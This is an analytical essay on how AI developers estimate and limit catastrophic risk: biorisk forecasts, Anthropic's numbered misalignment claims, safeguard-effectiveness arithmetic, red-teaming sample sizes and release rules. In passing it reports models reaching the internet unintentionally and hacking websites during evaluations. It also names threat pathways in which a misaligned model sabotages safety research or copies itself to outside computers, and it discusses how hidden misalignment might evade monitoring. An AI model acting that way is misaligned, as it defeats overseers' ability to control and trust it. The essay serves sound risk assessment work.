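A forecasting panel estimates the final probability directly, without working through the steps. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such study of AI and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. It also asked how that probability would change if AI reached certain abilities by early 2026.

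The median expert's answers were:

| Assumption | Probability in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI's abilities | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with strong safeguards | 0.4% |

The superforecasters' answers were similar. The safeguards in the last row include closed model weights, protection against jailbreaks, and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. These measures remove about nine-tenths of the increase. Governments and DNA suppliers control some of them, so an AI company could not attribute the whole reduction to its own filters.

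The 0.3% is the panel's overall forecast, not the risk in a world without AI, so it already allows for some chance that AI reaches these abilities by 2028. That allowance was probably small, because most of the experts expected AI to reach them between 2030 and 2040. But by April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model already matched the best virologists on the troubleshooting test. Going by the panel's own answers, the risk was therefore closer to 1.5% than to 0.3%.

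An increase of 1.2 percentage points is 120 times the invented company's limit of 1 in 10,000, for an event that kills at least ten times as many people as the one the limit covers. But the panel estimated the effect of AI in general. To find one model's share, an analyst would have to decide how much other models already contributed.

Subtracting one median from another can also be misleading. Suppose three experts give baselines of 0.1%, 0.3% and 2%, and the same experts give 1.5%, 0.3% and 2.5% if AI improves. The median rises from 0.3% to 1.5%, as in the real study, which is a difference of 1.2 percentage points. But the individual experts' increases are 1.4, 0 and 0.5 points, so the median increase is only 0.5. An institute that wants to estimate the added risk should publish the distribution of each expert's increase.

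The Forecasting Research Institute summarises the results as medians, each with a 95% confidence interval. These intervals don't show how much the experts disagreed. With 46 people, such an interval typically runs from about the 16th-lowest answer to the 31st, so the 15 lowest and 15 highest answers could be far more extreme without changing it. A company therefore can't use this summary to find out whether a third of the experts consider its model intolerable.

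Conditional forecasts can reflect more than the effect of the ability in question. If someone tells a forecaster in 2025 that AI will match the best virologists by early 2026, the forecaster may infer that AI is progressing quickly in general and raise the risk estimate for that reason too.

Events will not soon show who was right, either. If 2028 passes without such an epidemic, that will be almost equally consistent with estimates of 0.3% and 1.5%. It would take about 250 such years in a row to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1.

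Forecasters can, however, be tested on intermediate steps. In 2025, the company Active Site ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI models helped people with practical laboratory work. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results better than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk in 2028.

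The forecasters also thought that if a later trial found that AI made people five times as successful, the probability of an epidemic would only double. A simple risk model gives the same result if laboratory skill is the obstacle for a quarter of the risk, since 0.75 + 0.25 × 5 = 2. The forecasters' predictions moved much closer together, but they had seen each other's numbers as well as the trial results, so conformity may explain some of the convergence.

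### Anthropic's numbered claims

Anthropic uses structured arguments to assess the risk from its own models. Its August 2026 Risk Report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment here means roughly that a model is disposed to do something that a fully informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic considers the danger that a misaligned model with extensive access inside an organisation could abuse that access and make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic lists eight ways this could happen, including the model sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers.

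The argument starts with a formula. Anthropic divides misalignment into kinds it already knows about and kinds it doesn't. It then divides the unknown kinds into pervasive misalignment, which would appear across many situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which appears in so few that tests might miss it. For each type:

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

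Eight numbered claims then fill in the terms and cover what the formula leaves out:

| Claim | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | The models probably cannot do much that is misaligned without leaving visible signs |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low |
| 3 | Unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment is low |
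| 5 | Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment |
| 6 | Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent it if the misalignment is unknown and pervasive |
| 7 | The eight pathways cover the important threats |
| 8 | The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low |

This structure lets critics object to a specific claim. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, for instance, the blogger thezvi accepts Claim 3 but rejects Claim 6, arguing that pervasive misalignment that nobody has detected is unlikely to be under control. The blogger also disputes Claim 7, because showing that eight foreseen threats are under control provides little evidence about threats that nobody foresaw.

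None of the claims includes a probability, but the formula multiplies probabilities. If "probably prevent" means 60%, then 40% of the harm remains, and if it means 95%, only 5% remains, so the reading of that one phrase can change the result by a factor of eight. In an example from SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, two people seem to be arguing about a model's safeguards until someone gives a probability. One thinks the safeguards are too weak because an attack could kill over a million people. The other puts the chance of that at about 5% and considers 5% acceptable.

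The claims also depend on each other. Anthropic concedes that many of the other claims fail if Claim 1 is false, because Anthropic treats the lack of visible misalignment as evidence that there is little hidden misalignment. Suppose, for illustration, that if Claim 1 is true, there is a 1 in 100 chance of severe hidden misalignment and a 1 in 10 chance that monitoring would miss it, for a combined risk of 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that Claim 1 is false, in which case the two figures would be 1 in 5 and 9 in 10. The total risk is then about 1 in 100, and about 90% of it comes from the possibility that Claim 1 is false.

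There is some reason to doubt the monitoring. thezvi points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic did not notice until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

### From "very low" to "low"

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk from misaligned models very low but not fully negligible. In its April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept the rating at "very low" but said the risk was higher than for earlier models. In August it changed the rating to "low".

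Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) presented this as an increase in risk, but Anthropic attributes it mainly to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. According to the August report, the claims still supported "very low", and the company chose the higher rating out of caution. In April, by contrast, the rating had stayed the same even though the estimated risk rose. Anthropic has also used these terms loosely. In June, two months before it announced the move from "very low", it wrote of Mythos 5 that its assessment "remains that risk is low".

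The August change was still reasonable. If the rating represents expected harm, more uncertainty can raise it even when the most likely value stays the same. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The average is about 1 in 9,000, or eleven times the most likely value. Another, simpler reason for the higher rating, as thezvi points out, is that Claim 8 rates the risk of deliberate misalignment as "low", and the total risk cannot be lower than one of its parts.

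### METR's review of the February report

Outside reviewers can test whether an argument of this kind supports its conclusion. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

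Much of the problem was a survey about how people at Anthropic used the model. METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. METR's own earlier research had shown that it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic's summary of the results also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR further objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before automating it completely.

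METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Much of this evidence appeared only after Anthropic had released the model. Anthropic was therefore probably right about the risk, but METR says it would likely have disagreed based on the report alone. A reviewer who checks only whether the final rating is plausible would miss that the method is weak and might give the wrong answer for a more capable model.

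METR could find these faults because it saw the evidence, including some that Anthropic had not published. Anthropic's trustees did not request an outside review of the August report.

### What to demand of an estimate

Whichever method a company uses, a reviewer should ask for the exact event, the period, the baseline, the range, and the input that changes the result most. The published estimates vary in how much of this they provide:

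| | SaferAI's ransomware model | Epidemic forecast | Anthropic's misalignment rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Economic damage from one type of attack on small companies | A human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people | Catastrophic harm from misaligned models |
| Period | One year | 2028 | None in the eight claims |
| Baseline | Attackers with little or no help from AI | The panel's overall forecast for 2028 | Both absolute and marginal risk |
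| Range | A full distribution from simulations | A confidence interval for the median | A verbal rating |
| Most important input | No single factor dominates | AI's abilities and the safeguards in place | Claim 1, on hidden misbehaviour |

The epidemic forecast has the most clearly defined event, but little of the reasoning behind its number is visible. Nearly all of the ransomware model's reasoning can be inspected, though its event is far from a catastrophe. For a release decision, it makes sense for a company to build a risk model first and then ask a separate panel to estimate the total risk before seeing the model's result. If the two estimates differ by a factor of ten, the company's uncertainty is at least that large.

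An adequate estimate for the AI model in the running example might read as follows. Releasing the model with filters and identity checks adds 3 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of a biological attack that kills 10,000 people, compared with a world in which attackers have only textbooks and a search engine. The plausible range is 3 in a million to 3 in 10,000. The most important input is the share of the extra attacks that the safeguards stop, which the analysts estimate at 90%.

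Without safeguards, the model would add 3 in 10,000 to the risk. The top of the range therefore assumes that the safeguards stop none of the extra attacks, and the bottom assumes that they stop 99% of them. Because the range reflects uncertainty about the safeguards, more tests of the pathogen information the model can provide would hardly narrow it. A reviewer should ask the company to pay skilled people to try to get past the filters and identity checks, and to report how many succeed.

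## Working back from a risk limit to a test score and a safeguard requirement

Such an estimate comes after the company has built the model and its safeguards. Engineers need to know much earlier how capable a model can become before it needs safeguards, and how good those safeguards must be. Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk model to derive both from the risk limit. They suggest starting the risk model with a few important scenarios, because nobody can list every route to harm.

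The main argument for deriving capability thresholds from a risk limit is that the limit keeps the treatment of different dangers consistent, while capability tests are more reliable than risk estimates. This approach also reduces, but doesn't remove, the incentive to underestimate risk, because an estimate that only helps set a capability threshold has a less obvious effect on any one release.

Koessler and colleagues are cautious even about this indirect use, and want risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. A company might keep a threshold that looks too lax given the risk estimate because the ability has large benefits, or because it has good reason to distrust the estimate. They also suggest keeping the risk limit as a backstop in case a capability threshold turns out to be wrong or out of date. A company that exceeded the limit might then have to notify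 its board or a regulator, or run deeper tests. The caution makes sense when experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten, but it also gives executives an easy way to ignore an inconvenient result, so they should at least have to publish their reasons.

Raman, Madkour and colleagues at UC Berkeley adopted the idea but skipped most of the derivation in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They argue that estimates for rare, novel disasters tend to give a very broad range instead of a clear line, so they recommend a cut-off based on test results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under this cut-off, a model poses an intolerable risk if it raises an attacker's estimated chance of success, or the graded accuracy or completeness of an attack plan, by at least 25 percentage points. They chose that figure to represent a "substantial"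 increase and did not calculate it from a limit on deaths. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025), the same group argues that governments, academics and civil society should help set such thresholds.

### How effective the safeguards must be

The calculation itself is short:

added risk per year = attempts per year × share of attackers using the model × (success chance with the model − success chance without it) × (1 − safeguard effectiveness)

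Safeguard effectiveness here means the share of the extra successful attacks that the safeguards prevent. This differs from the share of dangerous requests they block, because an attacker whose request is blocked can try again.

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't describe the company in the running example. Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, and half of them use the model. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.001 with the model and 0.0001 without it. Before safeguards, the model adds a risk of 10 × 0.5 × 0.0009 = 0.0045 per year. If the limit on added risk is 0.0001 per year, at most 0.0001 / 0.0045, or 2.2%, of that risk can remain, so the safeguards must be about 97.8% effective.

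The same equation gives the capability threshold. Without safeguards, the largest allowable increase in an attacker's chance of success is 0.0001 / (10 × 0.5) = 0.00002. A model could go without safeguards only if it raised that chance from 0.0001 to no more than 0.00012, a 20% increase.

If the model is more helpful than the analysts thought, and the chance of success with its help is 0.005 instead of 0.001, the added risk before safeguards rises to 0.0245. The required effectiveness then rises from 97.8% to about 99.6%, so the safeguards may let through only about 0.4% of the added risk, less than a fifth of the 2.2% allowed before.

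The calculation also assumes that the model doesn't attract new attackers. If five more groups a year attempted an attack because the model existed, and all of them used it, they would add 5 × 0.001 = 0.005 to the risk before safeguards and more than double the total.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, do a similar calculation for cyberattacks, measuring harm in money instead of deaths. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in damage. To reduce this to $1 billion, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release would give them, so its safeguards would have to be about 98.5% effective. The added damage scales with their estimate of current cybercrime damage, $500 billion a year, which could plausibly be anywhere from $100 billion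 to $1 trillion. Across that range, the required effectiveness is about 93% to 99.3%.

Their limit is loose too. They took the $1 billion from a California law that applies it to a single incident, but compared it with a year's total from many crimes, most of them small. They also left out any help that AI gives defenders. They call the percentages audit targets, which is fair because the calculation shows what a company would have to prove but provides no evidence that any company has proved it.

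### From the limit to a test score

Testers can measure, for example, the share of untrained people who write a workable attack plan, but no test measures whether an attacker's chance of success has risen by 0.00002. Analysts therefore have to estimate how often someone with a workable plan would complete the remaining steps.

Suppose 10% of people can write a workable plan with only a search engine, and the model helps with planning but nothing else. The score at which the model uses up the limit then depends on the remaining steps:

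| Chance that the remaining steps succeed | Rise in planning score that uses up the limit | Score at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2 points | 10.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 points | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 points | 30% |

The middle row matches the example, since 10% of 1 in 1,000 is 0.0001. In that row, the threshold is so close to the baseline that a trial would need about 3,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the remaining steps are ten times harder, a trial of ordinary size is enough. The 25-point rise that Raman and colleagues recommend would keep the added risk within this limit only if the remaining steps succeed no more than once in 12,500 attempts. Nobody has measured that chance for biological attacks, so the mapping from test score to success chance is the weakest step in the derivation.

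A planning test also cannot detect further increases in risk once a model scores 100%. In the example, attackers succeed 1 in 1,000 times if the model lets everyone write a workable plan. A model that also helped with laboratory work might raise this to 5 in 1,000, and the safeguard requirement from 97.8% to 99.6%, but its planning score would still be 100%.

Anterola and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing their trigger separately from the risk limit. They propose that a model should need stronger safeguards once it can complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and they write that this trigger would stand even if their damage estimates changed. No model had completed the attack before 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too thin to support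 a number.

Even a clear trigger of this kind needs careful wording. With 2 successes in 10 runs, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Anterola and colleagues would fire the trigger when the lower end of that range is above zero, which happens as soon as one run succeeds. The result therefore depends heavily on how many runs the testers make. It also depends on how much computing the model may use in each run, since performance kept improving up to the largest budget tested. A company should fix the number of runs and the computing budget in advance, as Anterola and colleagues recommend.

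When a company has not worked out which test score corresponds to its risk limit, its report typically names tests but no score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* describes a framework in which the company promises to measure accuracy on public biology benchmarks but does not say what accuracy would be concerning.

### Whether red-teaming can tell 97.8% from 99.6%

A company usually tests safeguards with a red team, people it pays to try to get past them. If the attempts are independent and all fail, it takes 134 to show with 95% confidence that at most 2.2% would succeed, and 733 to show that at most 0.4% would. Fifty failed attempts would show only that the safeguards block at least 94% of attempts, at the same confidence level.

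An attempt here is a whole campaign to carry out an attack, not a single question. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines an attempt as more than two weeks of work by a novice. At two weeks each, 134 campaigns would take about five person-years and 733 would take about 28. A company could afford either, but a typical red-teaming exercise is unlikely to distinguish between the two requirements.

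Clymer and colleagues propose measuring how long it takes to get past the safeguards, which gives more information than a count of successes and failures. The method has four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to an attack.
2. Each red-teamer tries to get useful answers, and the company records the hours spent for each request fulfilled.
3. Experts estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with time invested, both without the model and with an unprotected version. Analysts add the red team's delays to the second estimate.
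4. Experts estimate how long attackers are willing to keep going. Combined with the number of attempts and the damage from each success, this gives the added risk per year.

Suppose an attack takes ten weeks with an unprotected model and the safeguards add fifteen. If only 1 in 50 of the attackers willing to spend ten weeks would spend twenty-five, the safeguards are 98% effective against that attack. A few red-teamers can measure the fifteen weeks reasonably well, but the 1 in 50 is a guess about how long terrorists would persist. Changing it to 1 in 250 would raise the effectiveness to 99.6%. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It can distinguish weak safeguards from strong ones, but I don't expect it to settle whether a company has met the stricter of these two requirements.

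Safeguards can also fail after the test. If a trick for getting past them spreads online, every attacker can use it. Suppose safeguards work perfectly except for a few days a year, when they fail completely and attackers get the model's full help. A requirement of 97.8% allows about eight such days a year, and 99.6% allows about one and a half. The allowance may be longer when an attack takes months to prepare. In a simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk passed the limit three months after such a trick appeared, so a developer that could fix the flaw or restrict access within one month would stay within the limit. A month would be too slow for an attack that takes only days.

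### Safeguards that fail together

Companies usually use several safeguards and can easily overstate their combined effect. Suppose a filter alone stops 90% of the extra attacks and identity checks alone stop 80%. If the two fail independently, 2% of the extra attacks get through (0.1 × 0.2), so the combination is 98% effective and meets the 97.8% requirement.

But an attacker who is skilled enough to beat the filter is probably also better than average at faking an identity. If 60% of those who beat the filter also pass the identity checks, 6% of the extra attacks get through. The added risk is then 0.00027, nearly three times the limit, even though each safeguard on its own performs as well as before. Two filters trained on the same examples can have the same problem, because a request that fools one may well fool the other.

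*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that simpler risk models often treat variables as independent or only weakly related. The Bayesian networks described earlier can represent connections between variables, but experts still have to estimate how strong each one is. It is better to measure the overlap directly by letting the same red-teamers attack all the safeguards at once.

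Banning red-teamers isn't always practical, since a company that keeps doing it learns little about its filters. Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving the red-teamers' accounts open, telling them each time they would have been banned, and adding a time penalty equal to how long it takes to get a new account. A separate team measures that time. A skilled red-teamer who avoids suspicion gets few penalties, so the result still reflects that some people are good at evading both the filters and the bans.

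A report with this error lists a percentage for each safeguard and a much higher combined figure, but includes no test of the whole system.

### Earlier versions and stolen weights

A company may also test a model before training is finished. If the early version gives attackers a 0.001 chance of success and the final version gives them 0.005, safeguards that are 98% effective leave an added risk of 0.00049, almost five times the limit. Safeguards can also change between test and release. In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the only difference is that the company fixes weaknesses less often after release than during the test, and experts have to argue that the less frequent fixes would not help a real attacker. A reader should check whether the report names the version the company tested, and whether its tools, computing budget and safeguards match those of the released product.

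Filters and identity checks do nothing against someone who has stolen the model's weights and runs them on another computer. In the first example, even if the filters were perfect, a 2.2% chance that every attacker will have the stolen weights throughout the year would use up the whole limit. A report makes an error if it measures safeguards only on the company's own service and leaves the probability of theft out of the estimate, even if it discusses security in another chapter.

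Customers can also weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it further on their own examples. Raman and colleagues therefore want red teams to test fine-tuned versions, and they argue that developers should have to meet some thresholds without counting safeguards. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer should assume that the safeguards are 0% effective, so the model would have to stay below the 0.00002 increase without them. Anterola and colleagues assume even more harm from published weights than from an unrestricted public service, because users can also modify the model and build it into automated tools.

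### A margin below the threshold

If a company sets its trigger at the capability threshold, a model above the threshold can pass when the test underestimates it. Suppose the threshold is a planning score of 30%, as in the last row of the table. With 100 participants, chance could easily make a model's score seven points too low. To be 95% confident that the true score is below 30%, the company would have to set the trigger at about 23%. If it also expects better prompts and tools to add five points after release, the trigger falls to 18%.

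The margin should also cover the time it takes to build safeguards, which is the purpose of Google's alert thresholds. In March 2025, according to Newman and colleagues, the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google thought a later revision might reach the critical level within months, and it sped up its work on safeguards.

Koessler and colleagues suggest a larger margin when the harm would be more severe or harder to reverse. Raman and colleagues add that models with published weights need one because the developer cannot withdraw them. For tests that compare a model with human experts, Raman and colleagues suggest acting when the model has closed half the gap between a novice and an expert, provided the rise is at least 10 points.

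A wide margin may delay a harmless model, and if false alarms are common, staff may stop taking the trigger seriously. Raman and colleagues also warn against treating every detectable improvement as intolerable, because developers would then have a reason to avoid sensitive tests. They suggest that companies do more testing after a small increase, and repeat the test with more people if the range of uncertainty includes the threshold.

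A missing margin is the easiest of these errors to find. A report with this error gives the same number for the trigger and the threshold, or lists a model's score as 29% against a threshold of 30% without giving a range.

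## Choosing a release rule when the estimate is very uncertain

A margin protects against an uncertain test score, but the risk estimate is usually far more uncertain. Companies can easily forget to say how they will compare such an estimate with a limit. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an organisation that accepts an AI system because its estimated risk score, 0.18, is below the approved threshold of 0.25. If that score were the share of 100 test cases that the system failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 27%. The organisation would need a release rule to decide whether such a result passes.

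### Median, mean and 95th percentile

In the running example, the limit is 0.0001 per year. The analysts' best guess for the model with safeguards is 0.00003, and their range runs from a tenth of that to ten times as much. Suppose they think the true risk has a 5% chance of being above this range and the same chance of being below it. They might describe this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve. The true risk is then as likely to be at least three times the best guess as it is to be at most a third of it.

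The best guess is the median, which the true risk is equally likely to be above or below. The mean, or probability-weighted average, is higher. If the true risk is below the median, it is lower by at most 0.00003, but if it is above, it could be higher by much more. For a lognormal estimate:

σ = ln(95th percentile / median) / 1.645

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

The answer depends on how wide the range is:

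| 95th percentile as a multiple of the median | Mean | 95th percentile | Chance that the true risk is above the limit | The model passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00004 | 0.00009 | 4% | Median, mean and 95th percentile |
| 10 | 0.00008 | 0.0003 | 19% | Median and mean |
| 30 | 0.00025 | 0.0009 | 28% | Median only |

The middle row is the running example. The company could truthfully tell its board that the mean risk is below the limit, and a critic could truthfully reply that there is a 19% chance the risk is above it. In the bottom row, the best guess is the same, but the analysts are less certain, and the model fails on the mean too. Executives who choose the rule after seeing these figures can usually get the answer they want, so they should choose it before the analysts start work.

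### Why nuclear regulators use the mean

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the mean risk estimate when a power company asks to change a licensed plant. In Regulatory Guide 1.174, it explains that this follows from the way its staff developed the limits. The mean is also practical because analysts can add the mean risks from fires, floods and other hazards to get the mean total risk. They can't add 95th percentiles this way, because several risks are unlikely to be near the top of their ranges at once. An authority that divided one risk allowance among several AI developers would also need figures it could add.

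The NRC treats the comparison between estimate and threshold as the start of a review. It considers an increase in core damage frequency very small if it is below 1 in a million per reactor-year. For increases between that and 1 in 100,000, the company must show that the plant's total frequency is below 1 in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider larger increases. It calls these lines intentionally "blurry", and its staff look harder at results close to them. But companies that approve their own changes don't get this flexibility. If their figure is above the line, they must treat the limit as exceeded or ask the NRC to decide. AI companies mostly approve their own releases, so they should follow the stricter rule.

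The mean includes only the uncertainty analysts put into their calculation. To check for errors in the model itself, the NRC expects the company to try reasonable alternative assumptions that would make the result worse and show that the plant would still generally stay within the limit.

This approach works less well for AI, because the mean depends heavily on the worst cases, and AI developers have far less data on those than reactor engineers do. In the bottom row of the table, two-thirds of the mean comes from the top 5% of the distribution. If the analysts dismissed that 5% as implausible, the mean would fall from 0.00025 to 0.00009 and the model would pass. A reviewer should therefore ask how the analysts chose the upper end of the range and how doubling it would change the mean.

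### What clean test results can show

More testing would narrow the range, but only slowly. If testers run n independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The exact bound is the rate p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to every practising surgeon. A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a certain complication can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 10%.

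Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If each trial is an automated question to an AI model, a company can easily run that many, but the trials will not be independent if most are rewordings of the same few requests. If each trial is a two-week campaign by a red-teamer, 30,000 of them would take about 1,150 person-years. Requiring 30,000 trials without a failure would also reject many acceptable systems. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would have a 78% chance of failing at least once.

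Engineers faced the same difficulty with aircraft software. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours formally excludes software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that it is unreasonable to exempt software when other risks have numerical limits. They calculated that, to an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for t hours without failure has an even chance of running another t hours without failure. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without failure, the observer would first have to see a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

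An observer can claim more by starting with a strong belief that the software is reliable, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief and not from the test. Littlewood and Strigini show that a good track record adds little. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1) / (n + 2). A company that had released ten models safely could claim only an 11 in 12 chance of releasing the next one safely, and even this assumes that the new model resembles the old ones. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so a company that retrains its filter after a jailbreak can't assume that its earlier clean results still apply.

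Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that testers would have to run one copy for over a million years, on average, to see a single failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years. They also tried extrapolating from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. For one program, programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years.

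Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive few inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. Language models partly fit this description, since a company can run thousands of copies without waiting for real users. It is harder to make the trials resemble what a determined attacker would do over several months.

Better tests can reduce the number of trials needed. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, judges a test by how much its result should change the odds that a model is dangerous rather than acceptable. Suppose a dangerous model fails 1 in 100 trials and an acceptable one fails half as often. By Kaur's formula, about 915 trials without a failure would cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 100. If the dangerous model fails only 1 in 10,000 trials, and the acceptable one still fails half as often, the same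 reduction would take about 92,000 trials without a failure.

If a red team can break 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of acceptable ones, a single failed attack cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A fixed set of questions would need about 4,400 clean answers to do the same if the dangerous model failed 1 in 1,000. But if the red team can break 90% of both kinds, a failed attack doesn't change the odds. A company could estimate these percentages by asking the team to attack versions of the model with deliberately weakened safeguards.

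Regulators sometimes approve systems that nobody can fully test. *Design for Validation* recounts that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on software to fly, even though the authority's head of avionics admitted that it could not fully verify the software.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Where testing falls short, a company has to rely on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk report gives only the probability of a catastrophe if its own reasoning is sound. The full probability has two parts:

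P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if so, the total risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is fairly optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

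Some people have feared that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. One analysis put the risk from a form of matter called strange matter at less than 2 in a billion per year of running a collider at Brookhaven in New York. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the analysis. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. The corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, but the people who approved the collider could not have known that the mistake was harmless.

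According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^−40 for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Any human argument has a far larger chance of containing an error, so the figure is almost useless as an estimate of the total risk.

Ord and colleagues argue that flawed reasoning behind an extremely low estimate is more likely to understate the risk than overstate it, because almost any alternative estimate is higher. They accept that their own argument could be wrong, but even someone who gave it only a 10% chance of being right should raise the one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million.

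The effect is smaller for the AI model in the running example, because its estimate is much higher. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the safety argument has a flaw that the range does not allow for, and that with this flaw the safeguards would stop nothing and the model would add 0.0003. The mean then rises from 0.00008 to 0.9 × 0.00008 + 0.1 × 0.0003, or about 0.000102, which is just above the limit. If the limit were one in a million, the 10% chance of this flaw would alone add 30 times the permitted risk.

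A second argument reduces the problem if it does not share the weaknesses of the first. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. Mangano co-wrote a later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider that used this approach. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and that any dangerous ones would already have destroyed certain stars that astronomers can still see. An AI company could compare a risk model with a separate forecast, but if both relied on the same report about the filters, a mistake in that report would affect both.

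### Five rules compared

Each of the main release rules deals with the uncertainty differently. The verdicts below apply to the running example before any allowance for a flawed argument:

| Rule | Verdict | Who bears the error | Effect on delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the mean | Release | The public, if analysts underrate the worst cases | Grows with uncertainty |
| Cap on the 95th percentile | Hold | The developer and its customers, if the model was safe | Lasts until better evidence narrows the range |
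| Expected cost against benefit | Release | The people an attack would kill, who may gain little from the model | Short if the model is valuable |
| Robust decision-making | Limited release | Customers who wait for access, and the public to a smaller extent | Partial |
| Precaution until ruled out | Hold | The developer and everyone who would have benefited | Possibly endless |

A cap on the 95th percentile is easier to explain than a cap on the mean, since it allows at most a 5% chance that the true risk is above the limit. It also gives the developer a strong reason to pay for better evidence. But it doesn't restrict how high the risk could be in the worst 5% of cases. Suppose the limit is 1 in 10,000, and there is a 96% chance that a model adds a risk of 1 in 100,000 and a 4% chance that it adds a risk of 1 in 10. The model easily passes the cap on the 95th percentile, but its mean risk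 is about 1 in 250, or 40 times the limit.

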